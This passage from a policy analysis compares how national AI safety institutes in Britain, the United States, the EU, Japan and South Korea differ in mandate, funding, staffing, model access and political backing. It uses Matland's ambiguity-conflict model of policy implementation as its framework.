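| Published findings | Many, some unflattering to developers | Mostly on Chinese models | Joint reports | Guides and joint reports | Joint reports |
| Flaws fixed | Several, according to developers | At least two, plus a share in Anthropic's redesign | None known | None known | None known |
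| Decisions changed | Probably the creation of a Cabinet committee | Little known influence | None known | None known | None known |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the British funding figure, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the AI Office's total staff. The testing totals are not comparable because Britain counted models while the US center counted evaluations, and one model can go through several evaluations.

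### What published comparisons measure

Researchers have compared these institutes since 2024, at first mainly to describe them. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes and listed a "clear mandate" among their shared traits. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* explains that the AI Office fell outside this group because its mandate was "much broader and stronger". The three institutes have since developed very differently, so whatever clarity their mandates had at the start did not determine their results.

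*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives countries more credit for a clearly defined oversight body than for one with an "unclear, limited, or overlapping mandate". Because it assumes that clarity is good, its scores can't be used to test whether clarity helps. It also groups unclear mandates with limited ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks, among other things, whether a country has a national research institution and whether its government has published a risk assessment method. A country could do well on those criteria even if its institute only writes guides.

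Other critics object to the remit governments chose, even when it is clearly written. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that institutes set up to monitor frontier models have "no tools for AI's present", meaning the systems that people in poorer countries already live with.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records who designed the tests and who ran the models in the international network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and South Korea, France and the AI Office ran some in the exercise on agents. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs, although Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing.

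Australia had no institute at the time, while Canada had one with C$50 million. A formal institute was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for running a test. Adan and colleagues caution that Canada may have chosen its role and that the reports may have left out some runs.

### Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes began in the same month without compulsory powers, and for about two years they had similar successes. They tested unreleased models together in 2024 and shared credit for Anthropic's redesigned safeguards in 2025. The US center also found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent on a regular budget of $10 million. A gap between them became obvious in 2026, when developers credited the UK institute with several findings in reports on their new models and the US center with none.

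Money explains part of this. By Transformer's estimates, the UK institute's lead in funding is larger than its lead in staff, so it probably also has more to spend per employee. Funding matters more as models improve, because testers need harder and more expensive tests. But the loan gave the US center more money in 2026 than its regular allocation, so a shortage of funds alone is unlikely to explain why its known findings in American models stopped that year.

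Political backing fits the timing better. The White House removed the US center's director in April, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. British ministers kept expanding their institute, whose chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and accepted its awkward reports, though no statute requires either body to publish. This fits Davis and Stazyk's survey results on vague goals and unsupportive politicians.

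Hostility from developers is an unlikely cause. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support, according to ABC News.

The institutes probably differ less in their testing than in what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that governments rarely report on their assessments and that the UK institute stands out for how much it shares. An equally good American finding is less likely to become public. Credits in developers' reports are better evidence of testing because they don't depend on a government's willingness to publish, though companies still choose what to include.

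### The AI Office and the UK institute

Rost rates the UK institute "failing" on its power to correct or halt AI systems and the EU AI Act "adequate". On accountability, Rost rates the UK institute "adequate", partly because it publishes reports and testing tools, and the Act "strained". These are one person's judgments, and they assess the whole Act as it stood before the AI Office could enforce its rules on models, but they describe the trade-off between power and accountability fairly well.

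The AI Office has more trouble hiring testers than the UK institute. *Regulating AI Agents* puts base pay for senior technical jobs at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 in the UK institute. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. The paper also attributes the Office's difficulty to the Commission's slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities, and finds no clear plan for obtaining computing power. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit, but only 36 were evaluating models when the powers took effect.

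The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. METR has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*. In the joint exercise on agents, the Office ran tests that others had designed, which Adan and colleagues call "execution without design". This is a sensible way to learn, but if the Office relied on outside tests to justify a fine, its own staff would need to understand them well enough to defend them in court.

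The EU's powers have not yet brought clearly better access. By September 2026, Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency Mythos 5 but had not given the UK institute Mythos 5.1. However, the EU agency got the older model three months late, and apparently by negotiation rather than by legal right. The UK institute was testing unreleased models again by November.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* concludes that the gap outside the EU is in "authority rather than in capability". This describes Britain's institute well but not Japan's, which lacks authority and had also been unable to carry out evaluations itself. The EU's AI Office has the authority but is still building the capability.

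### The US center before and after each renaming

*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, describes the British and American renamings as part of a shared move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, and its claim is about how governments present the work. Researchers can use the US center's history to compare the effects of a new name with those of new tasks.

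The center's name and written tasks both changed in June 2025. Its published assessments then turned mostly to Chinese models, while voluntary testing of American models continued. In autumn 2026 the name changed again, but the tasks barely changed, and the center kept publishing technical guidance. The worst disruption came between the two renamings, when the White House removed a director and officials restricted publication, and neither the name nor the written tasks reflected it.

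This comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2025 task list. The officials who rewrote the list already wanted to change the center, and might have redirected its staff even without rewriting it. The latest name is also only about two months old, so its effects may not have appeared yet.

The UK institute's research barely changed after it was renamed, except that it dropped its work on bias. This supports the view that an institute's name reveals little about what it does. Both governments now talk less about safety, but both still test for dangerous capabilities.

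### Where Matland's model fits

The UK institute has mostly resembled what Matland calls experimental implementation. Its remit was loose and provoked little conflict, and its results depended on the people and money available. The study of Mythos 5 is the kind of learning Matland hoped such policies would produce.

The September 2026 dispute over British access was closer to political implementation. Everyone understood that the institute wanted to test new AI models early, and the outcome depended on who could influence American companies. The implementation model correctly predicts that rising conflict can change what decides the outcome even when a mandate stays the same.

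The US center moved from experimental towards symbolic implementation. Officials cared about what words like "safety" and "super intelligence" stood for, and the strongest group in Washington decided what the center could publish. This model of implementation explains less well why the center still produced careful technical work, such as its assessment of GLM-5.2.

The AI Office's goals are fairly clear, but Meta and others object to how it pursues them. Matland would call this political implementation and expect power to decide the outcome. So far, the Office has had plenty of legal power but too few testers, a kind of shortage he associates with uncontested policies.

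South Korea's institute is probably the closest to administrative implementation, since it has a list of tasks and little open opposition. Under Matland's model, its results should depend on resources, and its staff of about 30 could do only limited frontier testing. Japan's institute looks experimental on paper, but its many partners mostly produced general guidance rather than the varied local results Matland would expect.

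Matland's definition of ambiguity is so broad that it makes the five bodies harder to tell apart. It counts missing technology as a source of ambiguity, so the limits of current testing make all five mandates ambiguous, even the AI Office's. His framework also doesn't treat a developer's consent as a separate factor. Consent matters here because testers can't start without access to a model, whereas officials running a vague school programme can start teaching.

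### Rival explanations

Age can't explain most of the differences. The British and American institutes date from the same month, and the AI Office and Japan's institute followed within about three months. Britain had a head start from its taskforce, and *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the think tank CFG, describes the British approach as flexible and startup-like, drawing on lessons from the pandemic. The American and Japanese institutes grew more slowly. Age matters more for judging legal powers, which are still very new in the EU and South Korea.

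Where developers are located explains the institutes' access to information better than their results. Thurnherr argues that the British and American institutes get information more directly because frontier companies operate in their countries. But location can't account for the UK institute having more known findings than the US center, since most of the leading Western developers are American.

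Location did matter when Washington intervened in September 2026. Stan quotes the reason given for wanting an American review first: "Because they're American companies." Institutes in Tokyo and Seoul have even less influence over those companies than London's does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see an advantage in Britain's position, because an institute outside the two AI superpowers can act as an honest broker. That may help Britain set shared standards, but it didn't protect its institute's access.

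The UK institute also changed leaders, with no visible interruption to its work, so leadership changes alone don't explain the US center's troubles. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the UK institute's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer, and two directors signed its letter to the prime minister in November 2026. The US center differed in that a director was removed after four days for political reasons, but there isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of that removal from the effect of weak political support generally.

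Money remains a strong explanation. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* puts the average budget of the network's institutes at $10 million, and Britain's is several times larger. But Britain's institute also differs in its staff and political backing, so its case alone can't show which of the three mattered most. Japan offers a partial test, because its institute received a much larger supplementary budget but was still short of staff the following April. More money therefore doesn't quickly make an institute capable of testing, though results over the next two years should show whether it eventually does.

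Secrecy is the hardest explanation to rule out. The US center may have done excellent classified work, and the AI Office may be evaluating models in confidence. Either would make the public record misleading. But secrecy can't explain Japan's weak record before 2026, because the Cabinet Office could see the institute from inside the government and still found that it couldn't carry out evaluations.

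### Whether each kind of vagueness has the same effect

Vague powers seem to help whichever side benefits from delay. In the US, that was the government. Anthropic had to obey the export controls in June 2026 and dispute the law later, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused a request. In the EU, delay would help the developer, which could launch a model while lawyers argued over whether the AI Office had the right to test it before release.

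None of this involved a testing institute with vague powers, since the British and American testers clearly have no formal powers. In some countries, though, the absence of formal powers can be misleading. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites a Japanese interviewee who said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japanese companies that depend on a ministry's goodwill are probably more likely than an American developer to read it that way.

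The effects of a vague remit depend on who runs the body and who supports it. The UK institute used its freedom to take on new research, and the US center continued its international cooperation without written instructions to do so. In Japan, the same kind of freedom may have let the institute's partners settle for general guides. The US center's unclear position on loss of control has had no visible effect so far, but it could give a future director an excuse to drop the subject.

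Vague definitions do little harm while testing is voluntary. The US center can test a model whether officials call it "AI" or "super intelligence", as long as the developer agrees. Definitions matter once they determine who has a legal duty. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 percent didn't fit conclusively into the EU Act's risk categories. Those categories cover uses such as hiring, not frontier models, but the result shows how much room for dispute a detailed statute can leave. The paper makes a similar point about the Code of Practice, whose flexible terms may help it adapt but also make it harder to enforce.

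Precise definitions are often missing where they would matter most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in its sample didn't define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy papers, "where precision carries the least consequence". A precise definition also has to cover the right models, and South Korea's exact threshold apparently covered none at first.
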